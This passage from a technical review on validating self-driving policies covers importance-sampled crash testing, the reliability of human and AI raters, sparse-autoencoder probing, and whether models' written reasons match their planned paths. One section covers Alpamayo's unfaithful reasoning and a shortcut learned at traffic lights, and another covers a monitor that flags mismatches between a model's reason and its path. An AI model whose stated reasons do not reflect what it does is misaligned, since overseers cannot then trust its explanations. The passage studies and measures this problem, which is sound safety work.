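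The search can find a failure much sooner than random simulation can, but like any set of deliberately difficult scenarios, it doesn't show how often the policy would crash on the road.

Random simulation does give a frequency, at great cost. Suppose that x describes everything the other road users do in one drive, and that p(x) is the probability of x in natural traffic. If a drive drawn from p ends in a crash with probability μ, then after n drives the relative standard error of the measured rate is

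√((1 − μ)/(nμ)) ≈ 1/√(nμ)

Estimating a crash probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% requires 100 million drives (1/(0.1² × 10⁻⁶)). About 100 of them would end in a crash, and most of the others would be uneventful.

Importance sampling draws the drives from a different distribution, q, that makes danger more common. It then multiplies each crash by p/q to correct for the exaggeration:

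μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ c(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here c(x) is 1 if drive x ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is right on average because q cancels out when q(x) · c(x) · p(x)/q(x) is summed over all possible drives, leaving the sum of p(x) · c(x), which is μ. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every drive that could happen naturally and end in a crash.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens naturally in one drive in 100,000, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those drives and never in any others. Its crash probability is one in a million. The tester puts a dangerous cut-in into half the simulated drives, so each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. In 2,000 drives there will be about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00002/2,000, which is again one in a million. The relative standard error is about 10%. Without the added cut-ins, the tester would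 need about 100 million drives to get the same precision.

### The Michigan experiment

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a 2023 University of Michigan study in *Nature*, is the best-known test of this idea on a real car. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to drive dangerously at the right moments.

The method starts with a model of natural traffic built from large recordings of human driving. Every tenth of a second, each surrounding vehicle either chooses one of 31 levels of acceleration or braking, or begins a lane change to the left or right, with probabilities taken from the recordings. A neural network then sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in, while the other vehicles keep driving naturally.

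Training such a network is difficult because at most moments no nearby vehicle could cause a crash, whatever it did. These moments contain no useful information and make it harder for the network to learn from the few that do. Dense reinforcement learning gets its name from removing these moments and joining the rest together. In one highway experiment, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. The training reward is highest for traffic that gives the crash estimate the least random error, so the network doesn't just learn to cause as many crashes as possible.

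In simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, the tested policy crashed in about one drive in 6 million in natural traffic and about one in 300 in the trained traffic. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence would take 190 million drives in ordinary simulation. With the trained traffic, it took about 91,000, which is 2,100 times fewer.

Crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic, but most of that increase did not make testing faster, because the crashes had unequal weights and a few heavily weighted ones add a lot of random error. If all the weights had been equal, about 9,400 drives would have been enough.

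The weighted results agreed with those from natural traffic, including the rates of different types of crash. But the simulation of natural traffic produced only about 37 crashes in 234 million drives, so its estimate of the overall crash rate is uncertain by about a third either way due to chance. The comparison is therefore precise enough to detect a large error in the method but not a moderate one.

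Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The tracks were empty, and the surrounding vehicles were simulated. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They calculated that natural traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, so the method was more than 100,000 times faster.

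The speed-up is real, but the crash rates do not describe the car on public roads. For the track tests, the researchers replaced their detailed traffic model with a simpler one to save time. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the test checked how it responded to those vehicles, not whether its cameras and lidar could detect them. The driving software was also modular, with a conventional planner instead of an end-to-end model.

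Later work has extended the approach. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that uses it to find chains of several unlikely events, which random simulation would almost never produce. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as half of an independent safety assessment. The proposed test counts crashes between other vehicles as well as those involving the tested car. It would therefore include a rear-end collision that the car causes by braking hard, which Waymo's collision avoidance tests could miss.

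### When the weights mislead

The correction works only if the tester knows p. If real drivers make dangerous cut-ins three times as often as the traffic model assumes, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins will be a third of the true rate, however many drives the tester runs. Errors like this are likely because even a large set of recordings contains few dangerous moves. People may also drive differently around a driverless car than around the human drivers in the recordings.

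The choice of q can make the estimate inaccurate even when p is exactly right. In the cut-in example, suppose the policy also crashes in one in a million drives without a cut-in, perhaps because it misjudges a bend. The true crash probability is now two in a million. Only 1,000 of the tester's 2,000 drives have no cut-in, so there is a 99.9% chance that none of those will crash. The estimate will then be about half the true rate, and the calculated margin of error will be as small as before. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single crash without a cut-in has a weight of about 2 and makes the estimate about 500 times too high. The method is right on average, but a single run will almost certainly give an estimate that is too low.

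Feng and colleagues had a version of this problem when they trained their network only on the traffic it was currently generating, and their estimate of the crash rate was too low. A network that never generates a certain dangerous move cannot learn from the crashes that move would cause, and the reward can even train it to avoid crashes that would make the estimate noisier. They solved this by collecting the training data from traffic with a fixed 1% chance of a hostile move.

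Weights also become unstable when there are many variables, because the weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for every decision in it. Suppose a tester raises each vehicle's chance of braking hard from 1% to 2% at every decision. One decision usually changes the weight very little, but a ten-second drive in which ten vehicles each make 100 decisions has 1,000 ratios to multiply. By a standard rule of thumb, 1,000 such drives give an estimate only about as precise as six equally weighted drives would.

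The Michigan method limits this problem by changing the behaviour of one vehicle at a few critical moments. Everywhere else p and q are the same, so the ratio is 1. However, a crash that requires three drivers to make unusual moves at once may remain very rare in the trained traffic. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that existing importance sampling methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions in complex environments, and proposes one that adapts q to the current situation.

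### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An algorithm that searches only for collisions can find one by making another car swerve into the ego vehicle from a metre away. Such a crash reveals nothing about the policy, since nobody could have avoided it. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) therefore replay each crash with a model of a careful and competent driver, and attribute the crash to the policy only if the model would have avoided it.

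By this standard, 88.7% of the crashes from the paper's own generator were attributable to the policy, about twice the share for the best earlier generator tested. More than half of the earlier generator's crashes would have happened to the careful driver as well. An engineer who tried to fix them all would waste a lot of time and might make the car too timid.

The 88.7% figure depends on which model of a careful driver is used. With two other models, the share of avoidable crashes was 79.7% and 97.1%, and only 2.2% of the crashes were unavoidable for all three. At roundabouts the share fell to 57.5%, partly because the main model can only brake, which helps less when vehicles approach from the side. A human who could also steer might have avoided some of the crashes that the model could not.

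Unavoidable crashes distract an engineer looking for defects, but a tester comparing the policy's crash rate with that of human drivers has to keep them, with their proper weights, because the human statistics include such crashes too.

Generated crashes can also be unrealistic in less obvious ways. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* criticises existing generators for producing implausible behaviour and motion, and a mix of crashes that differs from the mix in the real world. Its generator, CrashSim, looks up real crashes from similar surroundings and uses them as a guide.

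### What the search cannot reach

A search can find only combinations of what its designers allowed to vary. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) notes that falsification often uses a few hand-chosen variables because it scales poorly to the full paths of many road users. The Michigan traffic could accelerate, brake and change lanes, so it could not have produced Fail2Drive's printed wall or a zebra. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their study mainly covers moving vehicles and road layout, not conditions such as the weather.

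Fail2Drive has the opposite limitation. It includes obstacles such as walls and zebras, but nobody knows how often a car would meet them, so there is no value of p for converting its failures into a crash rate.

Liu and colleagues try to cover both needs by adding a second test that resembles a driving exam. It uses predefined scenarios with different levels of risk to check basic skills, such as following another car and responding when one cuts in. They cite a study in which more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, so a tester who looks only for unusual situations may miss failures in ordinary driving. The crash rate estimate can also reveal habits that the exam's predefined scenarios would miss, such as lingering in another driver's blind spot.

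Designers also have to decide what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues' exam and crash-rate test both record whether a crash happens. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses without hitting anyone, so both tests would have counted those drives as successes.

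## How far expert judgement of driving can be trusted

Crash counts miss dangerous driving that causes no crash, so developers also ask people to judge driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings of rare situations, with a score that compares a policy's planned path with paths that trained raters have marked.

### How Waymo chose and rated the scenes

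Waymo's software searched driving logs for situations in 11 categories, such as construction zones, cut-ins and debris on the road. In one batch of 6.39 million miles, it picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the driving.

For each scene, a labeler marks a critical moment, when the event is visible and the recorded car has begun to respond. A prediction model generates up to 64 paths the car could take over the next five seconds, and software narrows these to about a dozen that differ in speed and direction. Raters choose three, including at least one they consider appropriate.

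Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when several faults occur together. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the lowest score for a safe and feasible path.

These deductions are surprisingly small. If a rater applies them literally, a path whose only fault is a collision scores 8. If the car also reacts too late, the path scores 6, which still counts as safe, although the rater can choose to deduct more.

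### From three ratings to a score

A new policy will rarely plan exactly one of the rated paths, so the rater feedback score gives it credit for being close to one. It compares positions after three seconds and after five. If a rated path has s points, the policy gets

s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0), where d = max(Δlng/τlng, Δlat/τlat)

Here Δlng and Δlat are how far apart the two positions are along the road and sideways, and τlng and τlat are the distances allowed. Within those limits the policy gets all s points, and beyond them its score falls quickly. The calculation takes the best result from the three rated paths at each of the two times, averages these results and raises anything below 4 to 4.

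At 40 km/h or more, the limits are 4 metres along the road and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 metres and 1.8 metres after five seconds. These limits are halved at walking pace.

Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) and a cyclist is crossing 20 metres ahead. At this speed the limits are three-quarters of their full size. The raters gave a score of 10 to a path that brakes gently, at 1.2 m/s², and stops after 16 metres. The policy plans to brake at only 0.7 m/s², and the other two rated paths are too far away to matter.

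| | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered on the rated path | 13.2 m | 16.0 m |
| Distance covered on the policy's path | 15.45 m | 22.25 m |
| Difference | 2.25 m | 6.25 m |
| Difference allowed | 3.0 m | 5.4 m |
| Score | 10 | 7.0 |

The policy scores 8.5, but its path reaches the cyclist's position after 4.2 seconds, with the car still moving at about 12 km/h. The formula doesn't include the cyclist, so an extra six metres of travel gets the same score whether the road is empty or the car hits someone.

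*Poutine* (2025) reports that its driving model scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, while the recorded drives averaged 8.13. A reader could conclude that the model drives almost exactly as well as the recorded drivers.

*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that conclusion on 151 of Waymo's scenes by checking whether a policy's path adds any threat that the recorded drive did not have. Their reimplementation of Poutine added a threat in 65% of scenes. Even among paths in the highest band of the rater feedback score, 40% added a threat.

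In one scene, the policy scored a perfect 10 despite failing to yield to a cyclist. The path that Waymo's raters had marked 10 also failed to yield, although the recorded driver had clearly yielded. Better raters could have prevented this mistake. In another scene, the policy's path headed for the edge of the road in a sharp turn, but the scoring formula still gave it a 10 because it stayed close enough to the rated path.

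The 65% figure probably overstates the danger. Annotators had to flag any plausible future risk, and the recorded drive was the baseline for added threats, so the comparison could only count against the policy. The figure is still good evidence that two drivers with the same rater feedback score can differ a lot in safety.

### How often experts agree

Xu and colleagues do not report how often Waymo's raters agreed with each other. Betschinske and Peters (2025), in *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, measured agreement on a simpler task. They ran a basic emergency-braking system on drone recordings of traffic. Three people with a background in automotive engineering then used a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, to judge each time the system would have braked.

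The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is how much the labelers' answers about the same event differ, and Dₑ is how much they would differ if someone shuffled all the answers at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers generally consider values above 0.8 strong and values from 0.67 to 0.8 acceptable.

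| Question, for 204 activations | Alpha | All three gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the situation critical? | 0.711 | 69.1% |
| Was the system right to brake? | 0.697 | 73.0% |
| Would there have been a collision otherwise? | 0.655 | 72.1% |
| Would a driver want the car to brake? | 0.642 | 70.6% |
| Is the automatic classification correct? | 0.120 | 76.0% |

The last row looks contradictory. For that question, the labelers first saw how a set of rules had classified the event, and they nearly always strongly agreed with the classification. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for how people and AI controllers work together, warns that chance-corrected measures of agreement can approach zero when almost all the answers are the same. Suppose two people each approve 95 of 100 clips and reject five, with no clip rejected by both. They agree on 90 clips, but chance alone would give about 90.5,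 so their chance-corrected agreement is slightly below zero. A study therefore needs to report both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

An overall figure can also hide disagreement about the events that matter most. The rules classified 36 of the 204 activations as responses to real impending collisions, and at least one labeler was neutral or disagreed in 21 of these (58%), compared with 15 of the 168 activations (9%) classified as false alarms. Most of the disputed collisions were borderline, because the driver could have prevented them by accelerating slightly less or braking slightly more.

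Choosing the better of two paths should be easier than giving a score. For *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of paths from NAVSIM in which the recorded human had scored poorly on a rule for lane keeping or progress. The paper's main author, who had more than five years of research experience, labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded any that were too ambiguous. A single annotator may be very consistent, but nobody can tell which labels reflect good driving and which reflect personal taste. Song and colleagues acknowledge this risk of bias.

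A second team, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), then examined the same 1,166 pairs in *DriveJudge*. They removed 304 (26%) because they thought neither path was clearly better, although the first annotator had seen a clear preference in all of them. In a typical removed pair, the car crept forward on one path and stayed still on the other, and both were safe.

Training can make raters more consistent. In the study by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, three researchers agreed on the added-threat question in 79% of scenes, while two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. Two of the researchers had also been inconsistent at first, but they improved after the team added more examples to the instructions. However, the examples may also have taught them the team's own idea of what is dangerous.

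### When reviewers almost always agree with the rules

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement. Its benchmark changes the navigation instruction but not the scene, for example by telling a car that is already turning left to turn right. Written rules define whether the car should follow the new instruction, wait, reject it or finish what it is doing, and a program checks the planned path.

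Three reviewers judged 500 such cases for each of 23 policies without seeing the program's results. Their final judgement differed from the program's in only about 0.7% of the 11,500 evaluations.

Explicit rules probably explain much of this. People can answer "does the path turn into the side street?" more consistently than they can score a path from 0 to 10. But Li and colleagues had already removed scenes with ambiguous geometry, and the 0.7% comes from comparing the program with a consensus the reviewers reached after discussion, so it doesn't show how often the reviewers disagreed beforehand.

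Experts also show high agreement on multiple-choice questions. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (2026), expert labelers agreed with each other 93.9% of the time but matched the answer key only 88.7% of the time. They must sometimes have agreed on an answer that differed from the key, so high agreement doesn't guarantee that the answers are right.

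### What the replay leaves out

Raters can all make the same mistake if the replay leaves out something important. Betschinske and Peters' labelers saw only a top-down view, with vehicles drawn as boxes and no camera images, which the researchers think probably caused some of the disagreement. The labelers also overlooked faults in the data. In 38 events the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped. Each of the three labelers flagged between 50% and 97% of these events, and there was one that none of them flagged.

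The format of a replay also affects how accurately people judge it. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), people's best accuracy on basic questions about driving scenes was 65% with an animation and 56% with a collage of still images. People can misjudge live scenes too. In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that a loading school bus had no active signals.

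Waymo's raters have camera images, a map and the recorded movements of everyone nearby, including what happened after the critical moment. Knowing what happened next helps them see whether two paths would cross, but the policy did not have that knowledge. If a pedestrian at the kerb never stepped out, a rater who knows this may deduct a point from a car that sensibly slowed down.

The policy also gets help from its input, which includes the car's last four seconds of motion. By the critical moment, the recorded car has already begun to respond to the hazard, so a policy could continue the recorded braking without detecting the hazard itself.

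### Judging a path that nobody drives

The rater feedback score is an open-loop measure, so it can't show whether the policy in the cyclist example would correct its mistake by braking harder. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and explain that realistic sensor simulation would have required too much computing.

Scoring a plan without driving it can still be informative. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* found a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's overall rule-based score and closed-loop results for eight models, but distance from the recorded path did not predict those results. The rater feedback score would need a similar check against closed-loop results, especially because it also depends on distance, though from three paths instead of one.

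Raters could instead watch complete closed-loop runs in a simulator. They would see the consequences of the policy's decisions, although simulator errors could distort what they see. A run could also cover a school bus's entire stop rather than just five seconds.

### One failure in a million

Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one in a million situations takes about three million randomly chosen clips without a failure, by the formula used earlier for crash-free miles. Judging that many clips takes less labour than one might expect. Sun, Zheng and colleagues' annotators needed about 5.3 seconds per scene, and at that rate three million would take one person about 4,400 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work.

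Human error is the main obstacle. Suppose raters review three million clips from a policy that fails once in a million, and they wrongly flag 0.7% of the good clips, the rate reported in PlanContext. They will flag about 21,000 clips, of which about three are real failures. A second review of the flagged clips could remove most of the false alarms, but it would not find failures the raters had missed. To correct for those, the developer would need to know how often raters miss failures, and measuring that requires a large collection of known failures of the same rare kinds.

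Concentrating on rare scenes does not avoid the problem. If a policy passed all 1,505 of the dataset's test scenes, its failure rate in such scenes would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the 0.03% of driving that such scenes make up gives less than one failure per million, but that figure applies to driving as a whole only if the policy never fails in the other 99.97%, which no rater has watched. It also assumes that the test scenes are a random sample of rare situations and that the raters recognise every failure.

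### What experts do well

Experts are more useful for deciding what good driving means and for checking the tests. Sun, Zheng and colleagues turned California's driver handbook into 32 kinds of threat, including many that a collision check would miss. These tasks don't require estimating a failure rate, and one well-explained example can be enough to show that a rule is wrong.

Song and colleagues looked at why human drivers lost points in NAVSIM. Some lost them for moving slightly out of their lane to pass a stopped vehicle, which is sensible but breaks the lane-keeping rule. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found a similar fault in the Bench2Drive benchmark's comfort measure. Two models fell sharply in the ranking when comfort was scored per metre driven.

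PlanContext's reviewers found that NAVSIM labels lane changes inconsistently, marking some as "left" or "right" but not others. The 23 policies had succeeded in only 0.45% of cases that required a lane change on command. The inconsistent labels they learned from may be part of the cause, which would have been easy to miss without the reviewers.

### Language models as judges

Several teams have tried to replace raters with vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Song and colleagues trained one on pairs of paths, and it agreed with their annotator on 76.0% of the test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without this training. However, always choosing the recorded human's path would have matched 78% of the labels. This baseline is demanding because the model's input didn't identify the human's path, but it makes the 76% weak evidence that the model can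 replace a rater.

A model trained to judge driving can inherit the preferences behind its training labels. Song and colleagues took their labels partly from GPT-5, which followed the annotator's guidelines, and partly from an assumption that the human's path was better. Swapping the order of the two paths changed the model's verdict in 18% of pairs. The model can also misjudge changing traffic lights because it doesn't see a sequence of images.

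DriveJudge uses the language model only to decide which rules apply, and ordinary code then measures the path. For instance, the model can ignore lane keeping when a car has to go around a construction zone. DriveJudge's verdicts matched 82.8% of the labels on the cleaned set of pairs.

Sun, Xie and colleagues tested AI models as judges of 1,083 driving clips, 76.7% of which human annotators had called reasonable. GPT-5.4 judged 76.7% of the clips correctly, no better than approving every clip. It scored a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one 49% of the time, about the same as guessing, while DriveJudge did so 79% of the time. Newer general models may do better, but they would need to be tested the same way.

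In a test by Sun, Zheng and colleagues, a small version of GPT-5.4 found only 8% of the added threats. A much smaller model trained on the researchers' labels got 72% of the answers right in one test, and 100% after the team removed scenes on which the human annotators disagreed. The test set was small, but this suggests that many of that model's apparent errors came from ambiguous human labels.

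Other errors are specific to machines. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that six openly available models made confident driving decisions even without an image. Developers should test a judge with the images removed, and with the paths in both orders, before relying on its verdicts.

Automated judges do better on written material. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), an automated judge of driving models' written reasoning agreed with a human annotator in 92% of cases on one measure. Only one person annotated each text, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed more often.

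An automated judge could label three million clips without fatigue, but it would have the same blind spots in all of them. If it doesn't recognise a school bus's stop arm, labelling more clips won't correct the error.

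## What inspecting the network can and cannot show

Simulation tests and human ratings are based on a policy's behavior, so they can miss a policy that does the right thing for the wrong reason. A car that stops at red lights only because the car in front has stopped will pass most tests, but fail when it is first in the queue. Some researchers therefore study the network itself. They look for internal signals that correspond to things on the road, check whether the explanations some models generate match their driving, or try to prove that a network can never produce a certain dangerous output.

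### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

At each stage of its calculation, a network represents the scene as a list of numbers. The list is hard to interpret because a single number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, only a few of which can be active at once. If x is the original list, it calculates

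z = ReLU(TopK(W₁x))  and  x̂ = W₂z

TopK keeps the few largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ to make x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active for each scene, each one tends to represent something that recurs in the data. A researcher then looks at the scenes in which a feature is most active and gives it a name such as "car ahead".

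The label "car ahead" on a network feature is only a hypothesis about what the feature detects. A developer could use the feature as safety evidence only if it were active whenever there is a car ahead, including an unusual-looking one, and the policy's driving depended on it.

Gagvani and colleagues applied the method to a small planning model they had built. The model receives the front camera image, the car's last four seconds of motion and an instruction to turn left, turn right or go straight. It proposes 50 paths and picks one. The features fell mainly into four groups corresponding to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. The most active group matched the instruction in 98.3% of scenes.

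That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the model receives the instruction as an input. When the researchers combined each image with different instructions and motion histories, only about a third of the variation in the features involved the image at all.

The researchers also tested whether the features link camera images to the car's behavior. They used an AI image editor to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. Separately, they strengthened each feature by hand and measured whether the model planned to brake harder. A feature that rises when a light turns red should also cause braking. The two effects had the expected relationship in 61% of cases, against about half by chance, and their correlation was only 0.17.

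A few features had a reliable effect. Strengthening one of them increased the planned braking in all 64 scenes tested. But all the tests were open-loop, so they can't show whether the car would have stopped in time. The grouping also left out 125 of the 384 features because they were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes. That cutoff makes sense statistically, but it would probably exclude a feature for stopped school buses.

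### A shortcut at traffic lights

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined two published driving models, GTRS and iPad. GTRS gives each possible path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress, which makes it easier to trace what each score depends on. They set one feature at a time to its average value and measured how much each score changed:

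influence of feature i on score h = average of |fₕ(z) − fₕ(z with zᵢ at its average)|

Several features responded to a car ahead. As expected, they had more influence on the collision scores when the path would have hit that car. But one of them also influenced the traffic-light score. According to Motzkus and Bernhard, the model learned to use a close vehicle in front as a clue because, in the training data, it often means a junction or a red light.

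GTRS scored 99.9 out of 100 for obeying traffic lights, so the benchmark did not reveal the shortcut. A developer who knows about it can test it with a red light and an empty lane ahead. In iPad, the researchers found that removing the rear camera's images did not change the features at all. A developer could also test how iPad responds when a vehicle approaches fast from behind just as the car needs to change lanes.

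They then switched off three features in GTRS that seemed to have a harmful influence on several scores:

| NAVSIM score (of 100) | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 49.6 | 59.3 |
| No at-fault collisions | 91.8 | 97.2 |
| Stays on the road | 74.6 | 87.5 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Progress | 63.8 | 53.8 |

This is a large gain for a change that needs no retraining. Some of it may come from more cautious driving, since the car covers less distance. Motzkus and Bernhard do not report the effect of turning off three other features, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain depended on choosing these three. They also do not identify what the three features represent, so an engineer could use the repair without understanding the fault.

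In the experiment, the autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, but inserting it lowered the overall score from 52.4 to 49.6. The missing 0.5% evidently contained information the model needed for driving. A developer who finds no sign of a shortcut in the features therefore can't conclude that the network has none.

### Reasons written before the path

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models seem easier to inspect because each includes a language model that processes the camera images and writes a short reason for its driving, such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle since it is moving slowly ahead." A second network then turns random noise into a path over several steps. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) explains that this second network reads the language model's stored results, including those for the written reason, so the reason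 can affect the path.

When a driving policy outputs a reason along with its path, the reason counts as safety evidence only if it is true, the path matches it, and the path depends on it. A policy can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked whether the reasons a driving model gives for its actions are sound. They collected 150 reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator, and judged 100 of the reasons accurate, safe and logical. Most of the other 50 included claims that the images did not support, such as that a vehicle was directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 75 reasons for staying in the lane, 61 were sound, compared with only 16 of the 42 for changing lanes. One person labelled most of the examples. The researchers chose the examples for variety, so these figures are not rates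 for ordinary driving.

Alpamayo 1.5 also did badly when asked directly about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about which things in a scene affect the car and how its behaviour would change if they were different. Alpamayo got 36.9% right, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the family on which NVIDIA built Alpamayo, got 70.6%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may account for part of Alpamayo's low score. Training it to drive may also have made it worse at answering questions.

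### Whether the path matches the reason

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took every scene in which a model's reason mentioned moving left or right and checked whether its path ended on that side. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), and the earlier Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%). For AutoVLA, which also writes a reason first, the path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93%) on one dataset and in 66 of 74 (89%) on the dataset used for Alpamayo.

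The Alpamayo results look no better than chance, but the measure can misjudge small manoeuvres on curved roads. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the stated plan was to nudge left around a trash bin. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the road bent right, but relative to the lane the car had moved 1.5 metres to the left, as stated. If roads bend left and right equally often, and the bends move the path sideways more than the nudges do, a policy that always followed its stated plan would also score about 50%.

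AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart at the median, so many of its statements were probably about turns at junctions, which the measure handles well. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and its stated reason and path may agree because both follow it, even if neither affects the other.

Yu and colleagues' comparison is better because people judged each path against the road. Of the 100 paths with sound reasons, 74 did what the reason said and 26 did not. The 74% includes easy cases such as staying in the lane, so it can't be compared directly with the 46%.

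### Whether the path depends on the reason

Manalu and colleagues tested this by changing the text and letting the model plan again. They deleted the reason, rewrote its decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or replaced the decision with one from another scene. The table shows how many metres farther, on average, each change moved the path than a harmless paraphrase did. The last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images.

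| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Images blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path usually agrees with the reason it gives, but the path depends more on whether any text is present than on the text's meaning. Alpamayo 1.5's path does respond to the meaning, although even reversing the decision in the text moves the path only a fifth as far as blanking the images does. Checking only for agreement would have made AutoVLA's reasons look more trustworthy than Alpamayo 1.5's.

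Chembu and colleagues tested one scene, in which the car was accelerating through a green light. They gave Alpamayo 1.5 five contradictory reasons, including that the light had turned red and that the car should turn left. The planned path barely changed, even when they also hid the camera images and the car's past motion. One scene can't show that the reason never matters, and Manalu and colleagues' average could come from a minority of scenes in which the reason matters a lot.

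Seo and Joa measured the effect on driving. They ran the path-planning network both with and without access to the written reason, and combined the results at each step:

v = v₀ + w(v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the network's next adjustment to the path when it has access to the reason, v₀ is the adjustment when it doesn't, and w sets how strongly the reason affects the result. Setting w to 1 gives the original model, and 0 removes the reason's influence.

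In closed-loop runs in AlpaSim, the original model passed 252 of 300 scenes and had 13 at-fault collisions. Without the reason, it passed 243 and had 21 at-fault collisions. A controller trained to adjust w at each step did best, with 262 passes and 7 at-fault collisions. These results suggest that the reason helps, but that the model sometimes relies on it too much. But there was only one run per scene, and the difference between the original model and the version without reasons could be due to chance. In open loop, the plans were slightly closer to the human's path without the reason.

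Together with Manalu and colleagues' edits, this makes it likely that the written reason has a modest influence on Alpamayo 1.5, but a reader still can't assume that the reason gives the main cause of a manoeuvre. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object mentioned in a reason, the new reason omitted it, but the new path did not always follow the new reason.

### An alarm for broken promises

A mismatch between the reason and the path may be a useful warning even if the reason didn't cause the path. In Yu and colleagues' 100 examples with sound reasons, 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%).

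They built a monitor that gives an AI judge the written reason, the planned path and the path's position relative to the lane. They tried four judges, and with each one the monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths. The number of false alarms varied widely:

| Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) | Median time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 18 | Not measured |
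| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second, and only Jev could roughly keep up. But Jev flagged 42% of the safe paths, which would give a car about four false alarms a second. With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

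The monitor also can't detect an unsafe path that matches the car's stated reason, which accounts for the other two. Before the test, people had removed 50 examples with unsound reasons. These included eight more unsafe paths, almost as many as the nine that remained. A monitor in a real car would have to recognise unsound reasons by itself.

### What a formal proof can cover

Testing checks a network's behaviour on a sample of inputs, while a formal proof covers every input in a defined set. The proof establishes that for every input x in a set X, the output is in a set Y, so someone has to define X and Y mathematically.

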